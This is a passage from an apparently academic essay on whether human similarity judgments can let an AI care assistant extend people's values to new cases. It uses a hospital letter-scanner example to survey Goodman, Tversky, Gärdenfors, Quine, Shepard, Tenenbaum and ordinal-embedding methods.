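Goodman's argument assumes that people need features before they can judge similarity. In *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (1928), the German philosopher Rudolf Carnap had instead tried to construct all properties from one relation of remembered similarity between experiences, using a method he called quasi-analysis. If this worked for acts on the ward, people would only have to say which pairs of acts are alike, and developers could calculate the features from their answers.

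The method starts with a list of which pairs are alike, without any record of how they are alike. It then looks for groups in which every member is like every other, and to which nothing else can be added without making this false. Each of these groups counts as a property. Suppose there is a red disc, a blue disc and a disc that is half red and half blue, and people call two discs alike if they share a colour. The two-coloured disc is like each of the others, but the plain discs are unlike each other. This gives two groups, the discs with some red and the discs with some blue, so the method has recovered both colours from a list that contains no information about colour beyond which pairs are alike.

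It does not always go so well. Goodman pressed two difficulties, which he called companionship and imperfect community.

Companionship occurs when everything with one property also has another. If every disc with some blue on it also has some red, and the other discs are plain red, then all the discs are alike in having red, so the method finds one group for red and none for blue. A list of cases of letter-opening from 1937 would have had this pattern. Every act that exposed a secret also broke a seal, but some acts that broke a seal exposed only an advertisement, so the method would have found a group for broken seals and none for exposed secrets. A system that relied on the method would have lacked the feature of exposing a secret, which it needs to judge the scanner.

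Imperfect community occurs when every two things in a group are alike but nothing is common to them all. Goodman imagined three discs. The first is half red and half blue, the second is half blue and half yellow, and the third is half yellow and half red. Every two discs share a colour, so quasi-analysis groups all three and treats the group as a property, though no colour occurs on all of them. The method also misses the real colours. Only the first and third discs have any red, but the second is like both of them, so the method adds it to their group.

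Acts can be similar in pairs without all being similar in the same way. Opening a patient's letter damages property and exposes a secret. Telling a visitor the patient's diagnosis after promising not to exposes a secret and breaks a promise. Throwing away the patient's flowers after promising to keep them breaks a promise and damages property. Each pair shares a feature, but the only thing all three obviously share is that they are wrong. A system that treated the three acts as instances of one feature would have no way to recognize a fourth instance.

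Carnap knew of both difficulties before Goodman and thought extra assumptions could deal with them. Hannes Leitgeb later worked out conditions under which quasi-analysis recovers the right properties. One condition is that no property falls entirely within another, which excludes pairs like scarlet and red. It also excludes much of ethics, since reading someone's letters falls within invading their privacy. Leitgeb also showed that the method always gives a unique and adequate answer if similarity comes first and there is no earlier set of properties to recover. That might satisfy someone building a system of concepts from scratch, but it does not help the developers of the care assistant, because the patients already mind some things and not others, and the features have to match what they mind.

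Another remedy is to ask people about more than two things at a time. Guigon argues in *The Metaphysics of Resemblance* that resemblance can hold among any number of things and does not reduce to resemblance between pairs. People could then say that Goodman's three discs are not all alike, even though any two of them are. This deals with imperfect community but takes much more work, since 50 cases make 19,600 groups of three, sixteen times the number of pairs. It probably also changes the task, because most people would decide whether three acts are all alike by looking for something they have in common, and so would be naming the feature that the method was supposed to find.

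### Features with weights

The psychologist Amos Tversky accepted that features come before similarity and tried to describe exactly how people get from one to the other. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, questioned the usual practice of representing similarity as distance in a space. In his contrast model, people compare two objects by matching their features. Let a and b be the objects, and let A and B here stand for their sets of features. Their similarity is:

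s(a, b) = θ f(features in both A and B) − α f(features only in A) − β f(features only in B)

The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and the nonnegative numbers θ, α and β determine how much the common and distinctive features matter. If α and β differ, similarity can depend on the order of comparison. Tversky found that people rated North Korea as more similar to China than China was to North Korea. Distance cannot explain this, because it is the same in both directions. The kernels that Wynn and colleagues used have the same limitation, since they give each pair a single score.

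The model can be applied to the letter by describing each act by what happens to the seal and to the contents. Every feature concerning the seal has prominence p, every feature concerning the contents has prominence q, and θ = 1 and α = β = ½. Scanning and opening both reveal the contents but differ over the seal, so their similarity is q − ½p − ½p = q − p. Scanning and sorting both leave the seal intact but differ over the contents, so their similarity is p − q. If q is 3 and p is 1, the two scores are 2 and −2, and scanning is more similar to opening than to sorting. Swapping the values of p and q reverses this result.

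The contrast model can represent the patient's view and the clerk's view equally well, but somebody has to list the features and set their prominence before it gives an answer. Tversky recognized this when he described the list of features as "a product of a prior process of extraction and compilation". *On the similarity of features* goes further and argues that people identify the features themselves by judging similarity, so nobody can fix them in advance or independently of context. To list "reveals the contents" as a feature of both opening and scanning, someone must already have decided that reading a page and reading an image of it are the same sort of thing.

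Tversky did find a pattern in how the weights change. In one study he asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49 percent chose Sweden and 36 percent chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14 percent chose Sweden and 60 percent chose Hungary. He argued that people give more weight to features that divide the options into natural groups. The countries divided into communist and non-communist ones when Poland was an option, and by geography when Norway was. The shift is systematic enough to predict, but a developer who adds a third option to a question about scanning could change which of the original two options people choose.

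### Features that people find by comparing

Medin and colleagues agree with Goodman that similarity means little until something settles the respects in which two things are similar, but argue that comparing the things often settles this. In one experiment, they showed 24 students pairs of drawings and asked them to list the similarities and differences within each pair. Some drawings were ambiguous. One showed an object with three or four prongs, depending on whether the viewer counted a protrusion at the edge. Half the students saw it beside an object that clearly had three prongs, and half saw it beside one that clearly had four.

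The students tended to describe the ambiguous drawing in terms that fitted its partner. On average, 15.75 descriptions per drawing agreed with the partner and 4.86 conflicted with it. With unambiguous drawings, the students more often mentioned the features that set them apart, so a general habit of looking for agreement does not fully explain the result. Medin and colleagues conclude that the two things being compared together determine which features people notice, and that similarity is therefore changeable but not arbitrary.

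They also describe a study by Arthur Markman and Dedre Gentner with two scenes. In one, a woman receives something, and in the other, a similar-looking woman gives something to a squirrel. The researchers pointed to the first woman and asked what went with her in the other scene. People who had first rated how similar the scenes were were far more likely to choose the squirrel, which is also the recipient, than people who had not.

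This is the best answer to Goodman so far, because it suggests that people can find the relevant feature while they compare, without having picked it out beforehand. Someone who had never thought about scanners might compare scanning a letter with opening it and notice that the scanner plays the same role as the hand that tears the envelope, since both get past what keeps the letter private. This is an advantage for developers who cannot yet write down the rule.

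Asking people for similarity ratings does not remove the choice of features, because what people notice depends on what they are asked to compare. Scanning is ambiguous, like the drawing with the extra prong, because it can be described as reading a letter or as looking at an envelope. People who compare it with opening may think of it as reading, while people who compare it with sorting may think of it as looking. Both groups could then give high ratings for different reasons. The researcher would have influenced which features people considered by choosing the pairs, even without mentioning any features.

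### Distances in place of features

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors returned to the idea of distance in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), but replaced the single space of similarity with many, such as those for colour, shape, taste and time. People use whichever spaces matter in the situation and can stretch an axis when a dimension becomes more important. The spectator and the pilot at the airport can therefore compare the same bags in different spaces.

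In this account, a property is a region of a space. Gärdenfors holds that natural properties are convex regions, which contain every point on a straight line between any two of their points. One way to get such regions is to choose a typical example, or prototype, for each property and assign every other point to the nearest prototype. Similarity then helps create properties, which Goodman had doubted it could do. Two things can also be very similar without belonging to the same category, such as two shades on either side of the line between red and orange.

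Suppose the space for the ward has two axes, damage to the seal and exposure of the contents, each running from 0 to 1. Sorting is at (0, 0), opening is at (1, 1) and scanning is at (0, 1). If opening is the prototype of a wrong act and sorting the prototype of an acceptable one, scanning is at distance 1 from both, on the boundary between them. Doubling the exposure axis puts scanning at distance 2 from sorting and still 1 from opening, so it counts as wrong. Doubling the seal axis instead makes it count as acceptable.

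Conceptual spaces save developers from listing features for every case, and requiring categories to be convex excludes many contrived ones. But whether a category is convex depends on the axes, and someone has to choose those, along with the prototypes and the scale. Human vision largely settles these choices for colour, but no sense organ supplies an axis for something like the exposure of private contents. The philosopher Martin Peterson therefore has to get the dimensions from another source when he extends the approach to moral cases.

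Critics of Goodman use Tversky's and Gärdenfors's accounts to argue that dependence on context is no reason to dismiss similarity. Once a context fixes which properties matter, each account defines precisely how similar two things are. The critics also point out that Goodman's count of shared properties assumes that a property is just a class and that every class is a property, and one can reject either assumption. This is a good defence of similarity as a scientific concept. Goodman himself thought that similarity judgments are clear enough when context confines them, and that they remain useful outside philosophy.

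Developers, however, have to say which context the assistant is in when it encounters the scanner. If they ask people only how similar scanning and opening are, the clerk and the patient may each supply their own context. If they ask how similar the two are "as invasions of privacy", they fix the context by naming the feature. They could avoid naming privacy by asking how similar the two are for the purpose of deciding whether staff need permission. But people would still be led to think about permission rather than, say, keeping the post tidy, so developers would have made part of the choice themselves.

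### Properties that nature selects

All these replies leave people some choice about which features count. Another view is that this doesn't depend on people at all. The American philosopher David Lewis accepted that there are as many properties as classes, but thought that only a small minority, the natural properties, account for real resemblance. Two electrons resemble each other because they have the same charge, not because both belong to some arbitrary class that also contains a teapot. If "reveals private contents" is natural and "leaves the seal intact" is not, then scanning really is more like opening, whatever the clerk thinks.

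Lewis took his list of basic properties from physics, and it includes mass and charge. Blumson, like other critics, objects that ordinary objects don't usually resemble one another in these respects. On the ward, these properties might even suggest the wrong grouping. They could group opening with sorting, because hands move paper in both, and separate scanning, because it uses radiation. To be useful here, the list would have to include less basic properties, and philosophers disagree about which ones qualify.

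Blumson shows how easily an attempt to restrict the list can fail. The philosopher David Armstrong accepted combinations such as "sealed and private", provided something has both properties, but rejected alternatives such as "sealed or private". Suppose a letter has the properties "sealed" and "private". Then "sealed and private" is a property too. But "sealed" applies to exactly the same things as "sealed, or both sealed and private", and Blumson and Armstrong both treat such equivalent predicates as the same. This makes "sealed" an alternative between two properties, which Armstrong allows only if the two are really one. The same goes for "private", so all three must be a single property. Since this argument applies to any two properties of one thing, each thing has at most one property, and things that differ at all have none in common. The logician John Bacon had found this problem in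 1986.

Blumson prefers to keep all the properties and give them different weights. He leaves open whether the weights measure importance to someone, as Goodman thought, or naturalness, as Lewis thought, but argues that they should obey some logical rules. A combination such as "red and round" should count at least as much as "red", and an alternative such as "red or round" should count no more than "red". These rules avoid the result of the ugly duckling theorem, but they don't determine how to weigh two properties when neither implies the other. "Reveals the contents" and "leaves the seal intact" are two such properties, so the rules don't settle the scanner case.

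Even if privacy is a natural property, developers would have to discover that, and Lewis's view does not provide a way to do so. Similarity ratings would be good evidence only if people tend to notice natural properties, and someone would have to show that they do.

Guigon rejects the idea that the world determines which properties make things resemble each other. He argues that resemblance must depend on a person's perspective, because nothing else can explain how two people may disagree about it without either being at fault. This would be a serious problem for a philosopher who hoped to base the structure of the world on similarity, but it matters less to the developers of a care assistant. They want to extend the values people have, so they need the weights people give to seals and secrets, whether or not those weights reflect anything in the world itself. But the clerk and the patient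 give different weights, and a developer who averages their ratings has already decided how much each person's judgment should count.

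## Human similarity as a psychological fact

Researchers can measure the disagreement between the clerk and the patient without settling it. They can ask each how similar scanning is to opening and to sorting, then check whether the answers predict what each says about the scanner. This suggests a stronger reply to Goodman than any definition of similarity. People relied on thermometers long before they had a good theory of temperature, because the readings were stable and helped them predict when water would freeze. If similarity ratings are also stable, and predict how people extend a verdict from one case to another, a system can use them even though nobody can define similarity.

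### An innate spacing of qualities

This reply builds on the essay "Natural Kinds" (1969) by the American philosopher W. V. Quine. He agreed with Goodman that similarity is hard to define, but thought nobody could learn anything without a sense of it. An animal that gets food for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Quine inferred that animals, including people, are born with a spacing of qualities, in which some stimuli are closer together than others. Without it, the ellipse and the triangle would be equally similar to the circle, as in the ugly duckling theorem, and the animal could never form a habit.

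The same spacing explains why nobody is tempted to generalize with "grue". Two green emeralds look more alike than a green one and a blue one, so people expect the next emerald to be green. H*, the moral rule with a date in it, fails in the same way. It makes both opening a letter in 2029 and sorting the post in 2031 wrong, but nobody on the ward finds those two acts alike.

This describes how people generalize, but for emeralds we also want to know why the human spacing should fit the world. Quine's answer was evolution. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Evolution Quotes* (Evolving Thoughts, 2012), he calls the sense of similarity "presumably an evolutionary product of natural selection", in so far as it fits nature's regularities and makes our simple predictions succeed. The blogger thinks Quine is roughly right, but adds that people inherit a disposition to form a measure of similarity,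 not the measure itself. If so, upbringing partly determines how people group things, and ratings from one country may be a poor guide to another.

Evolution gives less support to people's sense of which moral cases are alike than to their sense of which colours are alike. Animals that confused ripe fruit with unripe went hungry, so selection could favour seeing their colours as different. It is much harder to say which moral judgments about secrets selection would have favoured. Hubálek (2025), in *On Two Underappreciated Motifs of Quine's Naturalism*, quotes the philosophers Joseph Heath and Catherine Rioux, who deny that there is any scientific consensus on how human morality evolved.

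Quine also thought that people partly outgrow the spacing they start with. He wrote that "color is king in our innate quality space, but undistinguished in cosmic circles." Khalidi explains in *Naturalizing Kinds* that Quine expected each science to replace the innate standard with its own. Chemists would compare samples by matching their molecules, and biologists would compare organisms by their common ancestors or their genes. One animal is genetically more similar to a second than to a third if it shares more gene variants with the second. Biologists who compare animals this way are counting identical parts and no longer need a general notion of similarity. Goodman had said that similarity tends to disappear under analysis, and Quine thought this happens in mature sciences.

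### How generalization falls with distance

In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a law of generalization that he thought would hold for intelligent creatures anywhere in the universe. If people or animals learn that one stimulus has some consequence, the probability that they expect the same from another falls off exponentially with the distance between the two in a psychological space:

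g(d) = e^(−d/μ)

Here d is the distance and μ sets how fast generalization fades. Each extra unit of distance multiplies the probability by the same factor. If the probability falls to 80 percent of its original value after one unit, it falls to 64 percent after two and about 11 percent after ten.

Shepard built an embedding of stimuli from data on how often people mistake one for another, or how similar they find them. He then plotted generalization against distance in that embedding and found the same kind of curve for geometric shapes, speech sounds, Morse code signals and colours. For colours, the curve held in pigeons as well as in people.

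Shepard's explanation for the exponential curve, according to *Unifying Principles of Generalization* (Wu, Meder and Schulz, 2024), is uncertainty about a "consequential region". A bird that eats a berry 10 millimetres across and finds it good knows that some range of sizes is good, but not how wide the range is or where it starts. If the range is s millimetres wide and is equally likely to lie anywhere that includes 10, the chance that it also includes a berry d millimetres larger is 1 − d/s, or zero once d exceeds s. If widths of 2, 4 and 8 millimetres are equally likely, the average chance that a larger berry is good is 0.71 at a difference of 1 millimetre, 0.42 at 2, 0.17 at 4 and zero at 8. The curve drops steeply and then flattens. If the probability of a width s is proportional to s × e^(−s/μ), the average is exactly Shepard's exponential.

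Early tests of the law used small sets of simple stimuli because the number of pairs to compare grows quickly as stimuli are added. In *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023) tested the law on 120 photographs each of animals, fruits and vegetables. An earlier project had already collected 214,200 ratings of how similar two pictures were. Marjieh and colleagues collected another 390,819 judgments by asking 2,406 people in the United States, if the animal in one picture had a certain enzyme, how likely it was that the animal in the other had it too. The enzyme was fictitious, so nobody could answer from knowledge of it.

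For each set of pictures and each question, researchers placed the pictures in a four-dimensional space and plotted people's answers against distance in that space. An exponential curve fitted better than a straight line every time, and a far more flexible curve fitted hardly any better than the exponential. The average correlation between the exponential curve and the data was 0.96, after a correction for noise in the ratings.

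That is impressive support for the shape of the curve but weaker support for the proposal, because the researchers derived the distances in each plot from the same answers they plotted against them. To find out whether similarity predicts generalization, one has to compare the similarity ratings with the enzyme judgments for the same pairs. The correlation between the two was 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and 0.36 for vegetables. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation that the two sets of answers have in common, which is about half for animals and 13 percent for vegetables. Noise probably explains some of the shortfall from a perfect correlation, since each pair of pictures received only about nine answers to each question.

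Marjieh and colleagues also suggest that people may weigh features differently when they generalize than when they rate similarity. They expect questions about other properties to prompt other kinds of reasoning. They chose an enzyme because people know nothing about it, but people have many beliefs about what makes an act wrong.

If similarity fades as Shepard described, it provides almost no guidance about acts unlike anything people have judged. The prediction for scanning was −0.8, a clear "wrong". For an act whose similarities to opening and sorting are only 0.02 and 0.01, the same formula gives (0.01 − 0.02) / 0.5 = −0.02, which is hardly a verdict. An assistant that notices this could stop and ask someone, which may be the best thing to do, but the strong standard requires a correct answer in these cases.

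### Similarity from hypotheses

The bird's possible ranges of good berries are hypotheses, so Shepard's explanation already derives generalization from hypotheses that the bird brings with it. Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, applied this idea to a game with the numbers up to 100. A computer program accepts some numbers and rejects the rest. A player sees one or more accepted numbers and estimates the probability that the program would accept various others. Eight people played, with results like these:

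| Accepted numbers | How players generalized |
|---|---|
| 16 | weakly, with 8 somewhat likelier than 9, and 17 likelier than 87 |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | almost all or nothing, yes for powers of two and no for other numbers |
| 16, 23, 19, 20 | by closeness, dropping below one half about 2 or 3 beyond the examples |

The second row looks like the use of a rule and the third like the use of similarity. Tenenbaum's model produces both with the same calculation. It starts with 5,083 hypotheses about which numbers the program accepts, such as "even numbers", "powers of two" and "numbers from 15 to 24", and gives each a starting weight. It discards any hypothesis that leaves out an example. Then, once for each example, it divides the weight of every remaining hypothesis by how many numbers that hypothesis covers. The probability that the program accepts a new number is the share of the total weight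 on hypotheses that include it.

The division favours small hypotheses. If the program accepted all 50 even numbers, four random examples would hardly ever all be powers of two. Only six of the 50 are powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), so each such example favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by 50 to 6. After four examples the factor is (50/6)^4, or about 4,800, and a single rule dominates. With 16, 23, 19 and 20, the best hypotheses are ranges of almost equal size. "Numbers from 16 to 23" gains only a factor of (10/8)^4, or about 2.4, over "numbers from 15 to 24", so many overlapping ranges share the weight, and the averaged probability that the program accepts a number falls gradually with distance from the examples.

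This model accounted for 91 percent of the variation in players' answers. A version that only counted shared features accounted for 74 percent, and one that always used the smallest rule accounted for 47 percent. Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths generalized the approach in 2001. Wu and colleagues describe how a distribution over rules produces generalization patterns like those in Shepard's and Tversky's theories.

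This confirms Goodman's view on the order of explanation. In the model, people start with hypotheses, and two numbers are similar to the extent that heavily weighted hypotheses cover both. Tenenbaum points out that "all powers of two, except 32 or 4" fits the second row of examples. A player who gave it as much weight as "powers of two" would judge similarity differently, and nothing in the examples would be evidence that they were mistaken.

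Goodman's further claim, that similarity is redundant once the features are known, does not apply to Tenenbaum's work, because he used similarity to find the features. A method called additive clustering takes people's similarity ratings and searches for the groups of objects that best account for them. For the digits 0 to 9, earlier studies had found groups with a common mathematical property, such as 2, 4 and 8, and runs of consecutive numbers, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4. Tenenbaum modelled his hypotheses on these groups. The ratings supply candidate properties that researchers can check against judgments of another kind, whereas Carnap had hoped to derive properties from similarity by logic alone.

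The check keeps this from being circular. But the method was impractical for a hundred numbers, so Tenenbaum extended the two types of group from ten numbers to a hundred himself. To do this, he had to decide which properties of the small numbers carried over to the large ones. A developer who has ratings for 50 acts and wants to cover all the acts that come up in a hospital would have to make the same kind of decision.

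In this account, similarity ratings are evidence about people's starting weights, so developers can use them to learn which rules people prefer. That answers H*, at least if the goal is to predict what people will say.

The preference for small hypotheses could still mislead the care assistant. Suppose a nurse gives it ten examples of wrong acts, and in each one someone tears open an envelope. If "do not learn private contents without permission" covers twice as many acts as "do not open letters", the ten examples favour the narrower rule by 2^10, or about 1,000 to 1. The assistant might have hesitated to scan the letter after one example, but after ten it would do so confidently. The calculation assumes that the examples are a random sample of all wrong acts, which would make the absence of scanners evidence that scanning is allowed. But the nurse gave no examples with scanners because the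 ward did not have one. When distribution shift introduces a new kind of act, a learner that reasons as people do in the number game can become surer of the wrong rule as it sees more cases.

### Rules, theories and reasons

Psychologists argued for decades about whether people generalize by rules or by similarity. Wu and colleagues use the example of a rule that might define a sandwich as food flattened between two pieces of bread. Anyone who knows the rule can apply it immediately to a new sandwich and combine it with other rules. But the rule excludes open sandwiches, and a learner has infinitely many possible rules to choose from. Similarity works better for odd cases, though it makes people hesitate over whether a hot dog is a sandwich. Most psychologists now favour models that combine the two, often similar to Tenenbaum's.

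Gaussian process regression, which Wynn and colleagues used for moral actions, is one of these combinations. Its kernel also defines a probability distribution over the functions that could connect actions with verdicts. Whoever chooses the kernel therefore decides which rules are plausible, without writing any of them down.

A critic could accept all of this and still object that people extend their values by reasons rather than by similarity. If someone asks the patient why the assistant shouldn't scan her letter, she will say that the assistant would find out what her sister wrote. She is unlikely to say that scanning resembles tearing an envelope. The same reason can also apply to cases that look very different. She might object just as strongly if the assistant worked out her sister's news from the times of her phone calls, which involves no letter, envelope or scanner.

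In a parallel from science, Khalidi describes how biologists first grouped vertebrates by their backbones and later by descent from a common ancestor. The group now includes some animals with no backbone, because biologists gave more weight to a theory of why these animals belong together than to the feature that gave the group its name.

### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx's method is to use reasons to extend values to new cases. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He has no record of how the cousin behaves around scorpions, but it is enough to assume that the cousin values health and an undamaged body, and knows that a scorpion threatens both.

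His other example is Miriam, who wants to avoid flu and believes that a vaccine would help. We can infer from this that she values vaccination, even if the subject has never come up. Conversely, if we see her getting the vaccine, we can infer that she values vaccination, and from this that she wants to avoid flu.

De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome o to a person as:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

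The term r(o) is the value that o has for its own sake. The sum runs over the other outcomes, x₁ to xₙ, that o makes more or less likely. For each of them:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(not x)P(not x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | not o) + V(not x)P(not x | not o)]

P is probability according to the person's own beliefs. The first bracket is what the person can expect regarding x if o happens, and the second is what they can expect if o does not happen.

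Suppose, with invented numbers, that flu is worth −100 to Miriam and its absence 0, and that she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 15 percent to 5 percent. The impact is −5 − (−15) = 10. If she dislikes the needle by 2, vaccination is worth 8 to her. If she were already immune, the impact would be zero and vaccination would be worth −2. De Font-Reaulx adds that the formula should treat o as something a person makes happen, not something they merely learn about. People who seek a vaccine may be those most at risk, so news of a vaccination could make flu seem more likely even though the vaccine reduces the risk.

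The formula handles the sealed letter without any similarity rating. If a stranger learning her sister's news is worth −10 to the patient, and scanning raises the chance of this from 0 to 90 percent, scanning is worth −9. The state of the envelope matters only if she cares about that too. The same reasoning covers unprecedented catastrophes, which would have almost no similarity to earlier cases. Nobody has had the chance to show an attitude to them, but they would destroy much that people are already known to care about. De Font-Reaulx thinks an AI system with a good model of human reasoning should easily infer people's attitude to them.

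He objects to the usual practice of representing a person's values with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Such a function can record that Miriam values both vaccination and freedom from flu, but not that she values one because of the other. A kernel also leaves out reasons. It can record that scanning and opening have a similarity of 0.8, but not that they are similar because of what the patient's sister wrote. It therefore cannot show that the similarity should vanish if the envelope contains only an advertisement.

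On this evidence the critic is right about a large part of human values, especially in new situations. But inference from reasons is also underdetermined. Miriam may have had the vaccine because her employer insisted, in which case she might care a great deal about getting a vaccination certificate but have no interest in a new flu drug. De Font-Reaulx would use background knowledge to choose between the explanations, as with Ben's anchovies.

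The chain of reasons also has to stop somewhere. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume, who imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man answers that he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason for hating pain. The formula represents such final ends as r(o) but does not show how to extend them. Suppose the scanner sends the text of the letter to the assistant and to no human being. It is unclear whether the patient's wish that no stranger should know her secrets covers a machine that tells nobody. If she values privacy for its own sake, she cannot appeal to a further end to decide, and she may have to ask herself whether the machine is more like a stranger or a locked drawer. People may therefore reason from one value to another most of the time and still need similarity when they have no further reasons to give.

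### When the target is also human

Quine had to explain why our sense of similarity should fit a world that exists independently of us. Values raise a different question, because the AI system has to predict something human. Many people have thought that whales are like fish, but their opinion had no effect on what whales are. But if patients find scanning a letter much like opening it, that may be part of why scanning is wrong on their ward.

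The argument has a modest version and an ambitious one. In the modest version, a person's sense of similarity is one of the causes of the judgment that the system has to predict. De Font-Reaulx defines a person's value for an outcome as how they would judge it if they encountered it. If the patient's sense of similarity will help produce her judgment of the scanner, then similarity ratings measure part of the process behind that judgment. This version doesn't require natural selection to guarantee that the process matches some outside standard.

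The ambitious version applies when there is no existing judgment to discover. A nurse who has never thought about scanners may form her view by noticing that scanning is like opening. Her sense of similarity then helps make the answer correct. It can't misrepresent her earlier view of scanners, because she didn't have one. Hubálek quotes a late note in which Quine wrote that similarity "is projected on the world from our associations". That gives a chemist a reason to be suspicious of similarity, but those associations are part of what someone studying a community's values wants to understand.

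An argument in *natural kinds*, a collection of philosophical quotations, also separates moral terms from terms for natural kinds such as "water" or "tiger". A brain in a vat whose perceptions are all illusions would know next to nothing about the kinds of things in nature. If moral knowledge worked in the same way, the brain would be just as badly placed to become morally wise, but a premise of the argument is that it is not. People seem able to work out what is cruel or unfair partly from resources they already have, and their sense of which acts are alike could be one of those resources.

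I find no such advantage for similarity in the enzyme study, since those judgments were also human and the ratings still predicted them unevenly.

 The modest version therefore depends on how well similarity predicts the verdicts in question, and only an experiment with verdicts can measure that.

### Error, change and revision

De Font-Reaulx's definition has a problem when people's judgments rest on a mistake. His example is someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe it hardly affects their health, and he leaves open whether an AI system should help them smoke. On the ward, a patient who thinks the scanner reads only the address will rate scanning as very similar to sorting. Developers can show her a scanned page before asking for her rating. But then they are trying to find out how she would judge if she knew the facts, and her present sense of similarity is only evidence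 of that.

Knowing the facts is not always enough to judge similarity correctly. In 1844 a Florida court had Jonathan Walker's hand branded with "SS", for "slave stealer", because he had tried to sail seven enslaved men to freedom. The people who convicted him knew what he had done, and they classed it with theft. A careful survey of their similarity judgments would have recorded that classification accurately. Anyone who thinks they were wrong, and not merely different from us, has to accept that a community's shared sense of similarity does not make its verdicts correct.

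A defender of the ambitious version could reply that they were wrong by their own standards, because they would have judged differently if they had listened to the enslaved men and thought honestly about what they heard. That may be true of many of them, but this reply changes the standard from the similarities people actually see to those they would see after better reflection, which no survey in 1844 could have measured.

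Quine's account of science treats this kind of revision as normal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* recounts that chemists regarded phlogisticated air as a kind until Antoine Lavoisier transformed their subject. According to Khalidi, an everyday category should give way to a scientific one if the two serve roughly the same purpose. Nurses who group draughts with infections because they think both make patients ill should therefore defer to medicine. But no discovery about paper or radiation corrects a patient who groups scanning with opening because she minds both. Her standards can still change through argument or hearing from people she had ignored, but she has nothing like a failed prediction to show that the change was an improvement.

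Developers therefore have to decide when to measure. A kernel made from this year's ratings preserves this year's standards, including the mistakes. Developers could collect new ratings every few years, but by then the system may have influenced the raters. If assistants scan letters for five years, patients may come to find scanning as ordinary as sorting the post. Their ratings would be the same whether they had learned that scanning does no harm or had just got used to it. Their familiarity with scanning could also change what counts as the right answer about it, whereas chemists' long familiarity with phlogiston did not make it exist.

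## Learning values from human similarity judgments

After developers decide whom to ask and when, they still have to decide how to ask. The form of the question determines how much work people do and can influence which features they think of. Developers ultimately want a value function, which scores every case, including those nobody has judged.

### Ways of asking

The simplest way to collect similarity judgments is to ask people for a numerical rating. Wynn and colleagues asked 200 participants to rate the similarity of pairs of actions from 0 to 100. Each participant rated 140 of the 1,225 pairs, so each pair received more than 20 ratings.

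But people use scales differently. Ellenberg and Jain (2019), in *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding*, point out that one person's 2 might be another's 4. They expect more consistent answers from triplet judgments, in which people only have to compare, for instance by saying whether red is more like purple or more like green. According to *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), people can also make these judgments without having access to how similar two things seem to them.

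A faster method is to have people sort cases into groups, but then each pair counts only as alike or not alike. *Mapping Images to Psychological Similarity Spaces Using Neural Networks* (2018) cites a comparison using 40 sounds, in which pair ratings were more accurate than sorting but took longer. People can also arrange all the cases on a surface, with similar ones close together. This is quick and works well, but a flat surface has only two dimensions, so someone who thinks scanning is like opening in one way and like sorting in another may have to compromise on where to place it.

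In a triplet question, researchers either name a reference case and ask which of two others is more like it, or show three cases and ask for the odd one out. *VICE* (2022) suggests that a reference case may influence which features people use, whereas looking for the odd one out makes them compare all three pairs. If the reference case is opening a letter, people may think mainly of what stands out about that act, such as the torn envelope.

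This can produce answers that no set of distances fits. Suppose someone says that scanning is more like opening than like sorting, because both reveal the contents; that opening is more like sorting than like scanning, because neither needs a machine; and that sorting is more like scanning than like opening, because both leave the seal intact. Each answer is reasonable, but together they require scanning to be closer to opening than to sorting, closer to sorting than sorting is to opening, and therefore closer to opening than it is to opening, which is impossible. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023) develops ways to check whether people's choices rule out a given kind of geometric space. Developers who skip such a check will still get an embedding, because the algorithm finds the points that violate the fewest answers or violate them least.

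People also disagree with one another. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) uses 2,555 triplets of words with at least 17 judgments each, and treats the majority's choice as the human answer. It also gives each triplet an agreement score, which is the difference between the two vote counts, divided by the total. A vote of 12 to 5 scores 0.41 and a vote of 9 to 8 scores only 0.06, a difference that the majority answer alone doesn't show. For a well-known set of object photographs, the best possible model could predict only about 67 percent of people's odd-one-out choices, compared with a third by guessing. People would probably disagree at least as much about scanners and secrets.

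### What the answers determine

Fifty cases allow 58,800 questions with a reference case, because each case can be the reference for 1,176 pairs of others. The answers constrain one another, so not every question has to be asked. *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms* (2019) puts the number of answers needed at roughly n × d × log n, where n is the number of cases and d the number of dimensions. For 50 cases in two dimensions, using natural logarithms, about 400 answers are needed. With far fewer, many different layouts fit all the answers.

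Suppose people answered every triplet question, and did so consistently. None of the answers contains a number, but they still determine the layout almost completely. Arias-Castro (2015), in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, proved that two layouts which agree on all triplets can differ only by a transformation of the form

f(x) = λR(x) + b

where R rotates or reflects the layout, b shifts it, and λ enlarges or shrinks it. The triplets therefore fix the ratios between distances, such as whether opening is twice as far from sorting as from scanning. The proof applies in the limit, as more and more cases fill a connected region of the space. With a finite number of cases, most points can move slightly without changing any answer. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026) takes up the same question for points on a sphere, where at best only rotation and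 reflection remain open.

The condition that the region is connected matters for value generalization. Ellenberg and Jain imagine two clusters of points on a line, one near 0 and the other near 1. Moving the second cluster 1,000 units away leaves every triplet judgment the same. They compare this to a list of words, half colours and half animals. People will reliably say red is more like blue than like a bird, but their answers don't determine how many times farther away the bird is, and Ellenberg and Jain doubt we should want them to.

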